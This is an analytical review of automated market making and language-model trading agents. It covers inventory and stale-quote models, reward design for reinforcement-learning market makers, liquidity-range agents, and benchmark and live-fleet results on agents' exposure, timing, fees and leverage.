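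The study also compared prices in 1.7 million real trades in four ETH–USDC pools with the midpoint of Binance's quotes. When ETH had moved more than 0.1% in a minute, traders who bought into a rise or sold into a fall got a price about 0.9 basis points better than the midpoint, even after fees. Those who traded against the trend got a price about 3.5 basis points worse than the midpoint. The pools lost on price changes that had already happened. Predicting trends would hardly have helped them, because after such a move ETH continued in the same direction by only 0.1 basis points over the next twelve seconds.

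Some market makers can also protect themselves by refusing orders from better-informed traders. In the model, though, a market maker that updates its quotes every twelve seconds has to refuse about 85% of informed orders, while accepting all others, to match the spread of one that updates every second. A public pool can't refuse any orders. Delays on stock exchanges are much shorter but still cost money. Adadurov and colleagues cite a study of London's FTSE 100 shares in which races to hit outdated quotes made up about 20% of trading volume and cost roughly half a basis point. A trading agent that takes several seconds to revise its quotes, perhaps because it consults a language model, would be closer to the pool's position than to its competitors'.

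### Inventory risk

Even if nobody is better informed, a market maker can lose on the shares it holds between a purchase and a sale. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency Trading in a Limit Order Book*, derived quotes that take this risk into account. Their formulas use these symbols:

- s is the current mid-price, halfway between the market's best bid and best ask;
- q is the agent's inventory, which is negative if it has sold shares it doesn't own;
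- σ is volatility, here in dollars per share over a day;
- T − t is the time left until the end of trading, in days;
- γ is the agent's aversion to risk;
- k measures how quickly orders dry up as a quote moves away from the mid-price.

If the agent holds q shares until the end, the variance of their value is q²σ²(T − t). An agent with risk aversion γ values the position at qs − ½γq²σ²(T − t), which is the market value minus a charge for risk. The prices at which it would be indifferent to buying or selling one more share lie on either side of

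reservation price = s − qγσ²(T − t)

and are γσ²(T − t) apart. Adding a profit margin gives the total spread between its bid and ask:

spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

The margin is a compromise between earning more per trade and trading more often. When γ is small, it is close to 2/k.

Suppose the mid-price is $100, volatility is $1 a day, one day is left, γ is 0.01, k is 10, and the agent holds three shares. Its reservation price is $99.97 and its spread is 21 cents, so it bids about $99.87 and asks about $100.08. The ask is closer to the mid-price than the bid is. In the model, the number of orders falls exponentially with distance from the mid-price, so the agent's next trade has a 65% chance of being a sale.

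If volatility doubles to $2, the reservation price falls to $99.88 and the spread grows to 24 cents. The agent should then bid $99.76 and ask $100.00, which gives a 92% chance that the next trade is a sale. For an agent that keeps its old volatility estimate, the chance stays at 65%, so it sells its shares too slowly when each one is twice as risky as before.

The spread grew by only 14%, whereas the stale-quote formula requires it to double when volatility doubles. In Avellaneda and Stoikov's model, traders know nothing about the next price move, while Adadurov and colleagues' model leaves out the cost of holding inventory. A real agent has to widen its spread because of informed traders and shift both quotes because of its inventory, and it will get both adjustments wrong if its volatility estimate is outdated.

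### Training a market maker on the wrong reward

These formulas require someone to estimate volatility and order flow. In reinforcement learning, the software instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. According to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), Chan and Shelton first applied reinforcement learning to market making in 2001, using simulated informed and uninformed traders who responded to the agent's quotes.

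Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on much more realistic data. Their simulator replays the order books of ten securities from January to August 2010, including the orders waiting at the five best prices on each side. The agent's inputs are its inventory, the distance of its quotes from the mid-price, and market data such as the spread, the latest price move, volatility and the balance of buying and selling.

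The agent has ten possible actions. Nine place one buy order and one sell order at various distances from the mid-price, either symmetrically or with one closer than the other. The tenth sells the inventory, or buys back what the agent owes, at the market price. If inventory reaches a limit, the agent may place only orders that reduce it.

The obvious reward is profit. Over each step, it equals

what the agent's trades earned relative to the mid-price + inventory × change in the mid-price

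If the agent buys 100 shares at $99.95 and sells them at $100.05, with the mid-price at $100, it earns $10 from the spread. If it holds 1,000 shares while the mid-price rises by ten cents, it earns $100 even if it quotes badly. An agent that trains on a period of rising prices can therefore learn that holding shares earns more than making a market. The firm wanted to profit from the spread, and a bet on rising prices can start losing money as soon as the trend reverses.

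Spooner and Savani tried two alternatives that reduce the inventory term by a fraction η. The symmetric version reduces both gains and losses, while the asymmetric version reduces only gains. The table shows what the agent receives for holding 1,000 shares through a ten-cent move when η is 0.7.

| Reward | Price rises | Price falls | Average if equally likely | Chance of a rise needed for holding to pay |
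|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw profit | +100 | −100 | 0 | Above 50% |
| Symmetric | +30 | −30 | 0 | Above 50% |
| Asymmetric | +30 | −100 | −35 | Above 77% |

The symmetric version gives more weight to income from the spread, but the agent can still gain by betting on price direction if the training data has even a slight trend. The asymmetric version penalises the agent for every position unless it can predict the direction with some confidence. The penalty grows with volatility, because larger price moves mean larger uncompensated losses.

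In the simulations, rewarding agents for raw profit often made learning unstable and did not produce the best agents. The asymmetric reward gave higher and more consistent returns. On data the agents had not trained on, the final design had better risk-adjusted results than simple fixed strategies and an earlier learning method. However, the replayed market can't react to the agent. Spooner and Savani argue that the agent's orders are too small to matter. That is reasonable for price impact, but no trader in the recording could notice a weakness in the agent's quotes and start exploiting it.

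Later work mostly accepts this diagnosis but tries different remedies. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) reports that agents rewarded for raw profit tend to build up large inventories and risk a big drawdown when prices trend. Its reward combines Spooner and Savani's asymmetric reward with a bonus for trading at good prices and a penalty on squared inventory. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that profit-only rewards can produce ineffective and unstable agents, and that adding a penalty improved profitability and limited risk. The 2026 work on prediction markets still uses the asymmetric reward in its baseline.

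*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler penalty, a constant times the absolute size of the inventory, and sells off anything above a limit at the end of the trading period. This discourages large positions but doesn't change with volatility. If prices are as likely to rise as to fall, doubling the size of the moves doubles the agent's risk but leaves its average reward from holding shares unchanged, so an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to hold fewer. In Avellaneda and Stoikov's model, the charge for the same inventory would quadruple. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* suggests adjusting the penalty for volatility as a future improvement.

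### Learned managers for price ranges

When the price leaves a liquidity provider's range, she can move the range or wait for the price to come back. Each move costs money and may prove unnecessary.

Anchuri (2026), in *RAmmStein*, trained an agent to decide every second whether to wait or recentre its range, which extends 1% on either side of the price. The agent uses Double DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action and a slowly updated copy helps correct overestimates. Its inputs are the price's position relative to the range, recent volatility, and an estimate of how strongly the price tends to return to its average. Recentring a $10,000 deposit costs $4.50, made up of $2 for the blockchain's transaction fee and $2.50 for exchanging half the deposit.

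The agent trained on ten days of ETH prices from Coinbase and was then tested in a simulation using two later days. It moved its range 51 times and earned 1.60% after these costs. A strategy that recentred whenever the price left the range did so 344 times and lost 8.40%. Never moving the range earned 1.13%, $47 less than the agent made.

Anchuri also expected the agent to learn a different rule. He thought it would be more profitable to leave the range in place when prices tend to return and to move it when they trend. The trained network moved the range sooner when prices tended to return, once the price was about 1.3 times as far from the centre as the edge of the range. In trending markets it waited until the price was more than three times as far from the centre as the edge. Anchuri's explanation is that a new range lasts longer when prices don't keep moving away from it. That is plausible,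 but two days of trading are not much evidence for it.

A bigger problem is that the 1.60% leaves out impermanent loss and every other change in the value of the deposit, as Anchuri acknowledges. For a range this narrow, the formula for loss-versus-rebalancing gives a loss of about 6% for each day the position is in range, assuming 5% daily volatility. The agent was in range for a little over half of the two days, so the loss would have been about 7%. Even if fees from arbitrageurs made up for half of that, the remaining loss would have exceeded the reported return. The simulation varies the transaction fee, and the agent loses 0.50% at $10 per move, but the more important test would include these losses and vary volatility.

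In *Improving DeFi Accessibility through Efficient Liquidity Provisioning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Brini (2025) do subtract loss-versus-rebalancing from their agent's reward, using a continuously updated volatility estimate. They also subtract $5 for transaction fees each time the agent moves its liquidity. The agent decides every hour whether to move and how wide to make the new range. It learns through proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the probability of each action in small steps. Xu and Brini trained it on about ten months of data from a Uniswap ETH–USDC pool, tested it on the next two months, and repeated this for eleven test periods up to January 2024.

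The agent beat a strategy that recentres a range of about 0.5% on either side every 500 hours in seven of the eleven periods. Adding up the results shows how uneven they were:

| Test periods ending | Agent's total reward | Fixed schedule's total reward | Periods the agent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | $17,893 | $1,555 | 1 of 1 |
| July 2022 to January 2023 | $9,286 | $862 | 4 of 4 |
| March 2023 to January 2024 | $26,782 | $30,302 | 2 of 6 |

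About three quarters of the agent's overall lead came from the first period. It trailed in the last six, even though it trained on new data before each one. ETH's price generally moved less in 2023 than in 2022, so active management may help more when prices move a lot, but the periods differed in other ways too. The fixed schedule is also a weak baseline, because a range that narrow can go out of date within hours and then stay unchanged for up to three weeks.

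These are all backtests, and neither study compares its agent with holding the two tokens. Drossos, Kirste and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Market Makers*, made that comparison for real positions in nine Uniswap v3 pools over 700 days from May 2022, but did not separate learned agents from people. In pools that pair a dollar token with a volatile one, the average position returned −0.61% relative to holding, counting both fee income and impermanent loss. A learned agent would have to beat that average by more than 0.61 percentage points, after its own costs, to leave its investor better off than holding the tokens.

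## How much of the market language-model agents hold, and when

A language-model agent that picks stocks usually accepts the market's price, so its result depends on which stocks it owns and how much of its money is in stocks. Wang (2026) measured both in three American markets in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Wang detected no benefit from the agents' choice of stocks. How much they invested, and when, accounts for much of the gap between their returns and the market's.

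### One decision

In rta-bench-1, Wang's benchmark, an agent starts with $100,000 and makes a decision after the close of every fifth trading day. The software around the model builds a prompt from information available at that moment:

- The market part labels conditions as risk-on, neutral, uncertain or risk-off. It also gives the readings behind the label, such as the trend of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the VIX, an index of how much traders expect prices to swing.
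- The account part gives the share of cash, the return so far, and the size and gain of each position.
- The stock part covers 56 large American companies. For each one it gives recent returns, the distance from average prices and from the 52-week high, trading volume, up to three headlines from the past 72 hours, and a news score between −1 and 1.

The model replies once, with a list of orders and a short reason for each. It might buy enough of one stock to make up 10% of the account and sell half of another position. An empty list leaves the account unchanged. Orders fill when the market next opens, and each costs 5 basis points plus a tenth of the overnight price change, with an extra charge for large orders. If the model buys $10,000 of a stock that opens 1% above its last close, it pays about $15 in trading costs.

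The agent can own at most ten stocks, and it can't borrow or bet against a stock. Cash earns the return on short-term government debt. The instructions describe the task and the reply format but don't set a target return, an acceptable drawdown or a share to hold in cash, so an agent that keeps half its money in cash is still following them.

### Three markets

Wang tested six models from four vendors, ranging from a small Llama model to mid-size commercial ones, in 91 runs. In the 48 blind runs, the software replaced company names and dates with codes so that a model would be less likely to recognise a period it had read about. The table shows each model's average return in the blind runs, in percent.

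| | 2026 rally (to 11 November) | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |

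All six models trailed SPY in 2026 and beat it in 2022. On an average day they had 57% of their money in stocks in 2026 and 44% in 2022. We can put these shares into the gap identity as a rough stand-in for β, with alpha and the return on cash set to zero:

2026: (0.57 − 1) × 12.1 = −5.2 points

2022: (0.44 − 1) × (−18.6) = +10.4 points

Averaged over all the blind runs, the actual gaps were −6.6 and +14.6 points, so the share in cash predicts the direction of both gaps and most of their size. Part of the extra lead in 2022 came from the agents' lighter holdings of growth stocks, which fell more than the rest of the market that year.

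The models held more of the market when they could see real names and dates. In 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the models could see this information, beta was 0.21 higher on average in the runs that showed it, and higher in 38 of the pairs. Those runs returned only 1.3 points more on average, and significant alphas were no more common in them.

An owner who wanted about half their money in stocks got roughly that in 2022 and 2026, but could have had the same split with an index fund and a savings account.

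### Selling near the bottom

Keeping a constant, small share of money in stocks would have done fairly little harm in 2020, because the market fell and then recovered. SPY lost 33.7% between 19 February and 23 March and reached a new high by August. The agents had an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, but cut that to 14% by the March low. They bought back slowly and had only 42% in stocks at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

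If an agent's share in stocks during each phase was halfway between its starting and ending values, it held about 41.5% during the fall and 28% during the rebound. A steadily cautious agent with the same average exposure would hold about 35% throughout. After falling 33.7%, SPY had to gain 50.8% to return to its old level. The table shows what this timing costs by applying the gap identity to each phase, again with no alpha and no interest on cash.

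| | Gap to SPY in the fall | Gap to SPY in the rebound | Return over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 35% in stocks | +21.9 points | −33.0 points | +3.9% |
| 41.5%, then 28% | +19.7 points | −36.6 points | −1.7% |

SPY returned zero over the decline and rebound. The agent that sold low and came back late beat SPY by less in the decline and trailed it by more in the rebound than the steady agent did, although its average share in stocks was no lower. The steady agent finished ahead of SPY because keeping its share at 35% meant buying stocks near the low. An investor who put 35% in SPY in February and left it alone would have broken even.

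Six of the blind runs, three each with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, give a more direct measure. These agents had 90% in stocks at the peak and lost 16.6% on the way down, about half of SPY's loss. They had 11% in stocks at the low, and would have needed an average of about 39% during the rebound to make back their loss by the time SPY had recovered.

Part of the reason may be that the prompt includes SPY's trend and each stock's recent returns, which come from past prices and so look worst near the bottom of a crash. Wang also found that, at any given decision, the agents tended to sell the stocks furthest below their 52-week highs. In March 2020 most stocks were far below their highs, so if the agents judged the whole market the way they judged single stocks, they would have sold nearly everything.

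In a smaller experiment, three models could also bet against stocks, and their timing was the same. In 2020 the agents placed these bets after the crash, and the stocks they bet against beat SPY by 2.2% over the next five trading days. Being allowed to bet against stocks lowered the year's return by 14.4 points. In 2022, when prices fell slowly over many months, it raised the return by 9.0 points. Selling after a fall can work when the fall continues. Because the three periods contain only one crash with a quick rebound, the 2020 result is weaker evidence of how this behaviour affects returns in general, though it is good evidence of how these agents behave in a crash.

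### Tests of stock selection

Wang also looked for stock-picking skill, starting with a regression of each run's daily returns that extends the single-benchmark equation to four factors: the market, company size, growth stocks, and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning).

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but a typical run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. Even a real alpha of 5% a year, which would be very good for a fund manager, would usually have gone undetected. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so the agents look unlikely to have had much skill on average. When the components of each run's return are added up ignoring their signs, exposure to the four factors made up 78% of the total in the median run.

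In 2020, the average alpha was −8.4% a year for GPT-5.6 Luna and −9.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wang suggests that the agents' stock choices may have cost them money. I think the negative averages could also reflect timing, because a regression with a constant beta can count timing losses as alpha.

Another of Wang's tests removes the effect of timing. It keeps the amount a run had in each position every day but swaps each stock for a random one from the same sector. Wang repeated this 200 times per run and ranked the agent's actual return among the random versions. An agent with no skill at picking stocks would have an average rank of 50 out of 100. The agents averaged 48, so their stocks were about as good as random ones.

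The results for individual trades are similar. Over 9,101 purchases and sales, the agents' average result in the five trading days after each trade was −0.10% relative to SPY (interval −0.30% to +0.09%), counting a sale as a gain if the stock then trailed SPY. Stocks they had just sold beat SPY by 0.32% on average, which suggests that they sold somewhat too early. After 20 days, the stocks they had bought were 1.01% ahead of SPY and the stocks they had sold were 0.94% ahead. Both groups did well because the list consists of companies that are among the largest today, which tends to exclude companies that did badly.

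Wang compared each run with versions that replaced the stock in every trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' average percentile rank was 54. With 91 independent runs and no skill, the average would typically be within about three points of 50, so 54 is not much evidence of skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, when four or five would be expected in each group by chance.

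The agents' stock choices did follow a consistent pattern. Wang reconstructed the information each model had at every decision and checked which features made a purchase more likely. Good news had the clearest effect. For the five models that traded regularly, a one-standard-deviation increase in the news score raised the chance of buying a stock, usually 3%, by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points. But the score had almost no relation to the stock's return relative to SPY over the next five days (rank correlation 0.004). In an experiment with two of the models, removing the headlines lowered returns by only 0.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7.

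A simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent in 2026 and 2020. It buys a stock when the average of its recent prices over a shorter period rises above the average over a longer one, and it makes no forecast. It traded the same 56 stocks at the same costs. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because Wang ran five textbook rules and this one did best, and an investor choosing a rule in January would not have known which to pick. The other four rules earned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, and four of the six models beat all of them. In 2022, five of the six models lost less than the trend rule or made a small gain.

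### Agents that beat their benchmarks

Other researchers have reported better results. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a replay of recent market data. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had agents trade simulated money at live prices. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built a system that combines language models with fixed rules and ran it in a simulated brokerage account.

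| Test | Period | Market | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | 3 March to 30 June 2025 | Fell sharply and recovered; equal holding of all 20 stocks +0.4% | −2.8% to +2.5% |
| Agent Market Arena (Qian and colleagues) | 1 August to 30 September 2025 | Tesla +46.9%, ether +18.6%, bitcoin +0.7%, BioMarin −6.9% | −38.7% to +40.8%, by asset |
| LiveTradeBench, US stocks | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | Technology rally in August, sharp drop on 10 October | +1.8% to +6.3% |
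| Jia and colleagues | 11 March to 28 August 2026 | SPY +14.4% | +34.5% |

None of these studies separated exposure from skill in the way that Wang did, so their returns need some interpretation.

In StockBench, 8 of the 13 models earned more than a passive portfolio of the same stocks, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns. These results are better than the abstract suggests, where Chen and colleagues write that most models struggle to beat buying and holding. The best model finished about two percentage points ahead. Holding a constant share of cash can't explain a lead of that size, because the passive portfolio ended almost where it started, but good timing could. The passive portfolio fell 15.2% from its peak, so an agent that held 12% cash during the fall and none during the recovery would have finished about two points ahead without picking better stocks. The agents began with all their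 money in cash, and the simulation charges no trading costs.

Chen and colleagues found the reverse of the rta-bench-1 result in two other periods. Every agent trailed the passive portfolio when prices fell, from January to April 2025, and beat it when they rose, from May to August. A preference for high-beta stocks would produce this pattern, though the study doesn't report betas. The models, stocks and trading frequency also differed between the two benchmarks, so caution may not be a fixed trait of language-model agents.

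StockBench also provides some evidence that agents benefit from reading the news. A Kimi-K2 agent earned 1.9% with all its information, 1.4% without news, and 0.6% without news or company fundamentals. But its return with 20 stocks had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across three runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

In Agent Market Arena, each agent decides once a day whether to buy, sell or hold a single asset. A buy earns the asset's next price change, a sell earns the opposite, and a hold earns nothing. Qian and colleagues combined four agent designs with five models. Of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset, 23 beat buying and holding, which doesn't support their conclusion that the agents did so consistently. Sixteen of the 23 were on BioMarin, the only asset that fell, and none were on Tesla, which rose the most. An agent that spends some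 of its time out of the market would tend to beat or trail buying and holding on the same assets.

Ten of the 23 wins came from a design called HedgeFundAgent. Its returns were identical for all five language models, so the choice of model evidently made no difference to its trades. It gained 39.7% on ether and lost 29.2% on Tesla, where betting against the price every day would have lost about a third. Another design, InvestorAgent, probably had the most impressive result, a 40.8% return on Tesla using GPT-4.1. Holding the stock returned more, 46.9%, but with larger swings, so InvestorAgent had the higher Sharpe ratio (return above cash divided by volatility), 6.47 against 6.00. That difference is small over two months, and the returns again leave out trading costs.

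LiveTradeBench lets agents divide their money between 15 large American stocks and cash. All 21 models made money over the 50 trading days, but the published results include no index return for comparison. The agents' use of cash was similar to what Wang saw in 2020, but on a smaller scale. During the August rally, the average share of cash fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. After the sharp drop on 10 October, most agents moved money back into cash.

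To check that the agents were not guessing at random, Yu and colleagues recalculated the agents' returns as if each allocation had taken effect several days late. If the agents were responding usefully to new information, a delay should lower their returns. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, delays cost about 2%. On stocks, a two-day delay raised returns very slightly. The Polymarket result is some evidence that timely information mattered there, although 17 of the 21 models lost money on that market. For stocks, the test gives little sign of useful timing, and it can't show whether the gains came from the market as a whole.

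Wang's agents used mid-size models at most, so a stronger model might choose stocks better. Yu and colleagues found almost no relation (a rank correlation of 0.054) between a model's stock returns and its score on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes between their answers. But luck affects 50 days of returns so much that a modest advantage for stronger models could have gone unnoticed. Wang points out that live tests, such as Yu's and the AI-Trader benchmark, cannot leak future information but also cannot be repeated over the same days with a newer model.

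The account run by Jia and colleagues returned 34.5%, about 20 points more than SPY, but no language model directed it. The system includes one model that reads company news and another that assesses the economy, but for the entire period the account ran on the fixed rules that take over when a model's answer is missing. It ranked about 160 stocks by their returns over the previous one and three months and aimed to hold the top ten, a momentum strategy closely related to the trend rule that did so well in Wang's 2026 test.

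The account was also much riskier than the index. Its drawdown was 26.8%, against 6.3% for SPY, and its Sharpe ratio was lower. An investor who had borrowed to hold 2.4 times as much SPY would have earned roughly the same return before interest, with a drawdown of about 15%.

Jia and colleagues did test the language models in simulated replays of nearly the same period. In one version the system used no language model, in another the models' scores could adjust stock weights and cash, and in a third the economic model's recommendation set the share of cash directly. All three returned between 55.5% and 58.7%. These returns are too high to take literally, since the replay beat the real account by 25.8 percentage points over the days they shared. The comparison between versions is more useful, and the differences were well within what chance could produce. When the economic model controlled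 the cash, its recommendation on nearly every date was to keep 5% in cash. A fixed rule to hold 5% did about as well without calling a model.

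## Position size, leverage and trading costs in live fleets of agents

Wang's agents picked stocks about as well as chance, but they paid little to trade and could not borrow, which limited how much they could lose. Agents that trade cryptocurrency often pay more per trade, and many use leverage (the size of a position divided by the money put up for it). An agent with no skill can then lose most of its investor's money even if prices end where they began.

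### Two fleets from one company

Detailed records of such agents are scarce, partly because many so-called trading agents hardly trade. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) looked at Virtuals, a platform where people had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025. The paper's interviews suggest that most of these agents only make basic connections to outside services and that autonomous trading is rare.

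An exception comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that has run two fleets of agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 people each put real ether into a vault, and agents traded it for 21 days from 26 February 2026. The agents could buy any of 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend on popularity. At intervals, the token with the lowest market value was eliminated and its holders were compensated in the leading token. Every agent used the same Qwen model. About every five minutes, each agent received data on the market and its portfolio and chose to buy, sell or do nothing.

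The second fleet, DXAP, trades perpetual futures on the exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts follow an asset's price and never expire. Users created 500 to 599 agents, depending on how one counts, from June to August 2026, and roughly 100 were active at a time. Most agents traded on paper, with $10,000 of imaginary money at live prices. A few users also traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000.

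Owners in both fleets set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading frequency, risk, trade size, holding period and diversification. They could also write strategies in plain language.

Barton and colleagues work for the company that runs both platforms, and outsiders can't inspect DXAP's raw data. But they report heavy losses, so there is less reason to worry that they overstated performance. A bigger problem is that the paper-trading accounts leave out slippage (the difference between the expected price and the price obtained) and funding (the periodic payments between the two sides of a perpetual contract). These accounts also close failing positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would. Real accounts making the same trades would probably have lost more.

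### What a 2.3% fee does

Each swap in DX Terminal Pro cost 2.3%. An agent that buys a token and sells it at the same price keeps 0.977 × 0.977 = 95.5% of its money, so the token has to rise 4.8% for the agent to break even. After ten such round trips at unchanged prices, the agent has 63% of its money left.

Only the money that an agent trades pays the fee, which makes the sliders important. At the lowest frequency setting, agents traded in 2.8% of their turns, or about 8 times a day. At the highest they traded in 16.8%, or about 48 times a day. The trade-size slider moved the amount per purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%. Supposing that half of all trades are purchases and that the agent later sells what it bought, fees alone would cost roughly this much per day:

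| | 2% of the money per round trip | 95% of the money per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 round trips a day | 0.4% | 16% |
| 24 round trips a day | 2.2% | 65% |

Most of the ether was in agents whose position sizes and leverage kept trading costs well below the highest levels. The whole fleet traded about $20 million, which implies fees of about $460,000. If ether was priced between $1,500 and $3,000, those fees were 3% to 6% of the value of the 4,984 ether deposited.

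The weight the agents gave to fees depended on the layout of the prompt. The same team's earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), describes tests run before the launch. Moving one sentence about the fee from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of reasoning that mentioned it from 3% to 74%. At one stage, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to do nothing. DXRG cut that share to under 10% by mentioning the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily moves of 10% to 50%.

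That comparison could mislead an agent. A token that moves 30% in a day may rise or fall, so an agent that can't predict the direction should expect to gain nothing from the move, and it still pays 4.5%.

### Half the money, or 92% of it

Barton and colleagues report a median "true return" of 0.492×, which presumably means the typical vault ended with about half of what its owner put in. Only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Yet together, owners withdrew 4,589 ether, 92% of what they had deposited.

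Both figures can be right, because the median gives every vault equal weight while the total gives more weight to larger vaults. If nine owners each deposit 1 ether and get back half, while a tenth owner deposits 50 and gets back 49.8, the median return is 0.5× and the group withdraws 92% of its deposits. Owners could also withdraw ether that their agents had not spent, so a large vault that barely traded would have raised the total.

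Some of the withdrawn ether may have come from the token pools. According to DXRG's launch announcement (2026), the pools started with ether that participants had committed in advance, and agents could win some of it by trading against the pools. The published figures don't break returns down by vault size or trace the source of the withdrawn ether, so we can't tell from them how much each explanation contributes. Either way, the 92% figure is a poor guide to a typical owner's result.

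### Buying and selling together

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. They could not communicate, but they all used the same model and received the same market data. Each purchase also added to the trading volume and price rise that the next agents saw.

Crowding like this is expensive in an automated market maker. If a constant-product pool holds 100 ether and 100 agents each spend half an ether on its token, the pool ends up with 150 ether and the price rises to (150/100)² = 2.25 times its starting level. The first agent pays about the starting price, and the last pays about 2.25 times as much. If they all then sell, the price falls back along the same path, and an agent that was last to buy and last to sell loses 56% before fees. The group as a whole recovers its 50 ether, minus about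 2.3 ether in fees.

Barton and colleagues also found crowded selling, with 3,878 occasions when at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest case, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, typically less than ten seconds apart.

The agents didn't all behave alike. In their earlier paper, Barton and colleagues report that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same token. This doesn't show that buying and selling were balanced, because a window with 400 purchases and one sale counts too. Portfolios became more similar over the three weeks, partly because the rules kept removing tokens.

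The tournament data can't separate the effect of a shared model from ordinary enthusiasm for rising prices. A test before the launch gives a better idea of the effect of a shared prompt. In that test, a token called DOGPANTS crashed as it was about to be eliminated, and the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holders were entitled to compensation. The prompt had mentioned the crash before the payout. After DXRG put the payout first, the share of capital that agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

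DXAP's agents favored the contracts shown on their screen. The software listed nine: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. These accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% if the agents had picked at random. Agents entered the third-biggest gainer 290 times and the fourth, which was just off the list, 160 times. Because the two were otherwise much alike, Barton and colleagues conclude that the list caused the difference. Chasing recent gains wasn't profitable. Prices had risen by 1.4% on average in the four hours before entry, and in the next four hours they fell by 0.07%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

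### How leverage costs money

Suppose an asset rises 4% one day and falls 4% the next. An account without leverage loses 0.16% over the two days (1.04 × 0.96 = 0.9984). An account that resets its leverage to 5x each day gains 20%, then loses 20%, and ends down 4% (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

More generally, if the asset's daily return has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, an account at constant leverage L grows each day by about

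Lμ − L²σ²/2

The first term is the expected gain, which grows in proportion to leverage, and the second is the drag from volatility, which grows with the square of leverage. At 4% daily volatility, the drag is 0.08% a day without leverage and 2% a day at five times leverage. The asset would have to gain an average of 0.4% a day to keep the five-times account from shrinking. Growth is highest when L = μ/σ². For an asset with the same volatility and an average gain of 0.1% a day, that is about 0.6, which means keeping some of the money in cash.

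The formula assumes that the account survives long enough to benefit from a recovery. An agent that puts up $1,000 for a $5,000 position would lose the full $1,000 if the price fell 20%. The exchange closes the position slightly earlier, while the collateral still covers the loss. This is called liquidation, and under DXAP's simulated rules it happens when the price has fallen about 19.7%. If the price then recovers fully, someone who bought the asset outright has lost nothing, but the agent has still lost nearly all of its $1,000.

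DXAP keeps the collateral for each position separate, so a liquidation doesn't affect the rest of the account. A typical position was around $5,000 in an account that started with $10,000, so leverage on the whole account was only about one half, and the volatility drag was a negligible 0.02% a day. Liquidations and ordinary losing trades reduced returns much more.

### Five times leverage in every market

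Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had moved in the 24 hours before entry. The daily volatilities here are converted from their hourly figures.

| Daily volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2.4% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
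| 3.4% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4.6% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 6.0% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 8.6% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

A 19.7% fall wipes out a position with five times leverage. That fall is about 13 daily standard deviations in the least volatile group of assets but only 2.3 in the most volatile. To keep the same safety margin in the most volatile group, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9. The agents left their leverage unchanged and took somewhat larger positions in the more volatile assets.

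The liquidation rate rises mostly between the first and third groups and is roughly flat after that. Returns get steadily worse across the groups, even excluding liquidated positions. But the median position lost money in every group, so adjusting leverage to volatility would have reduced the losses without turning them into gains.

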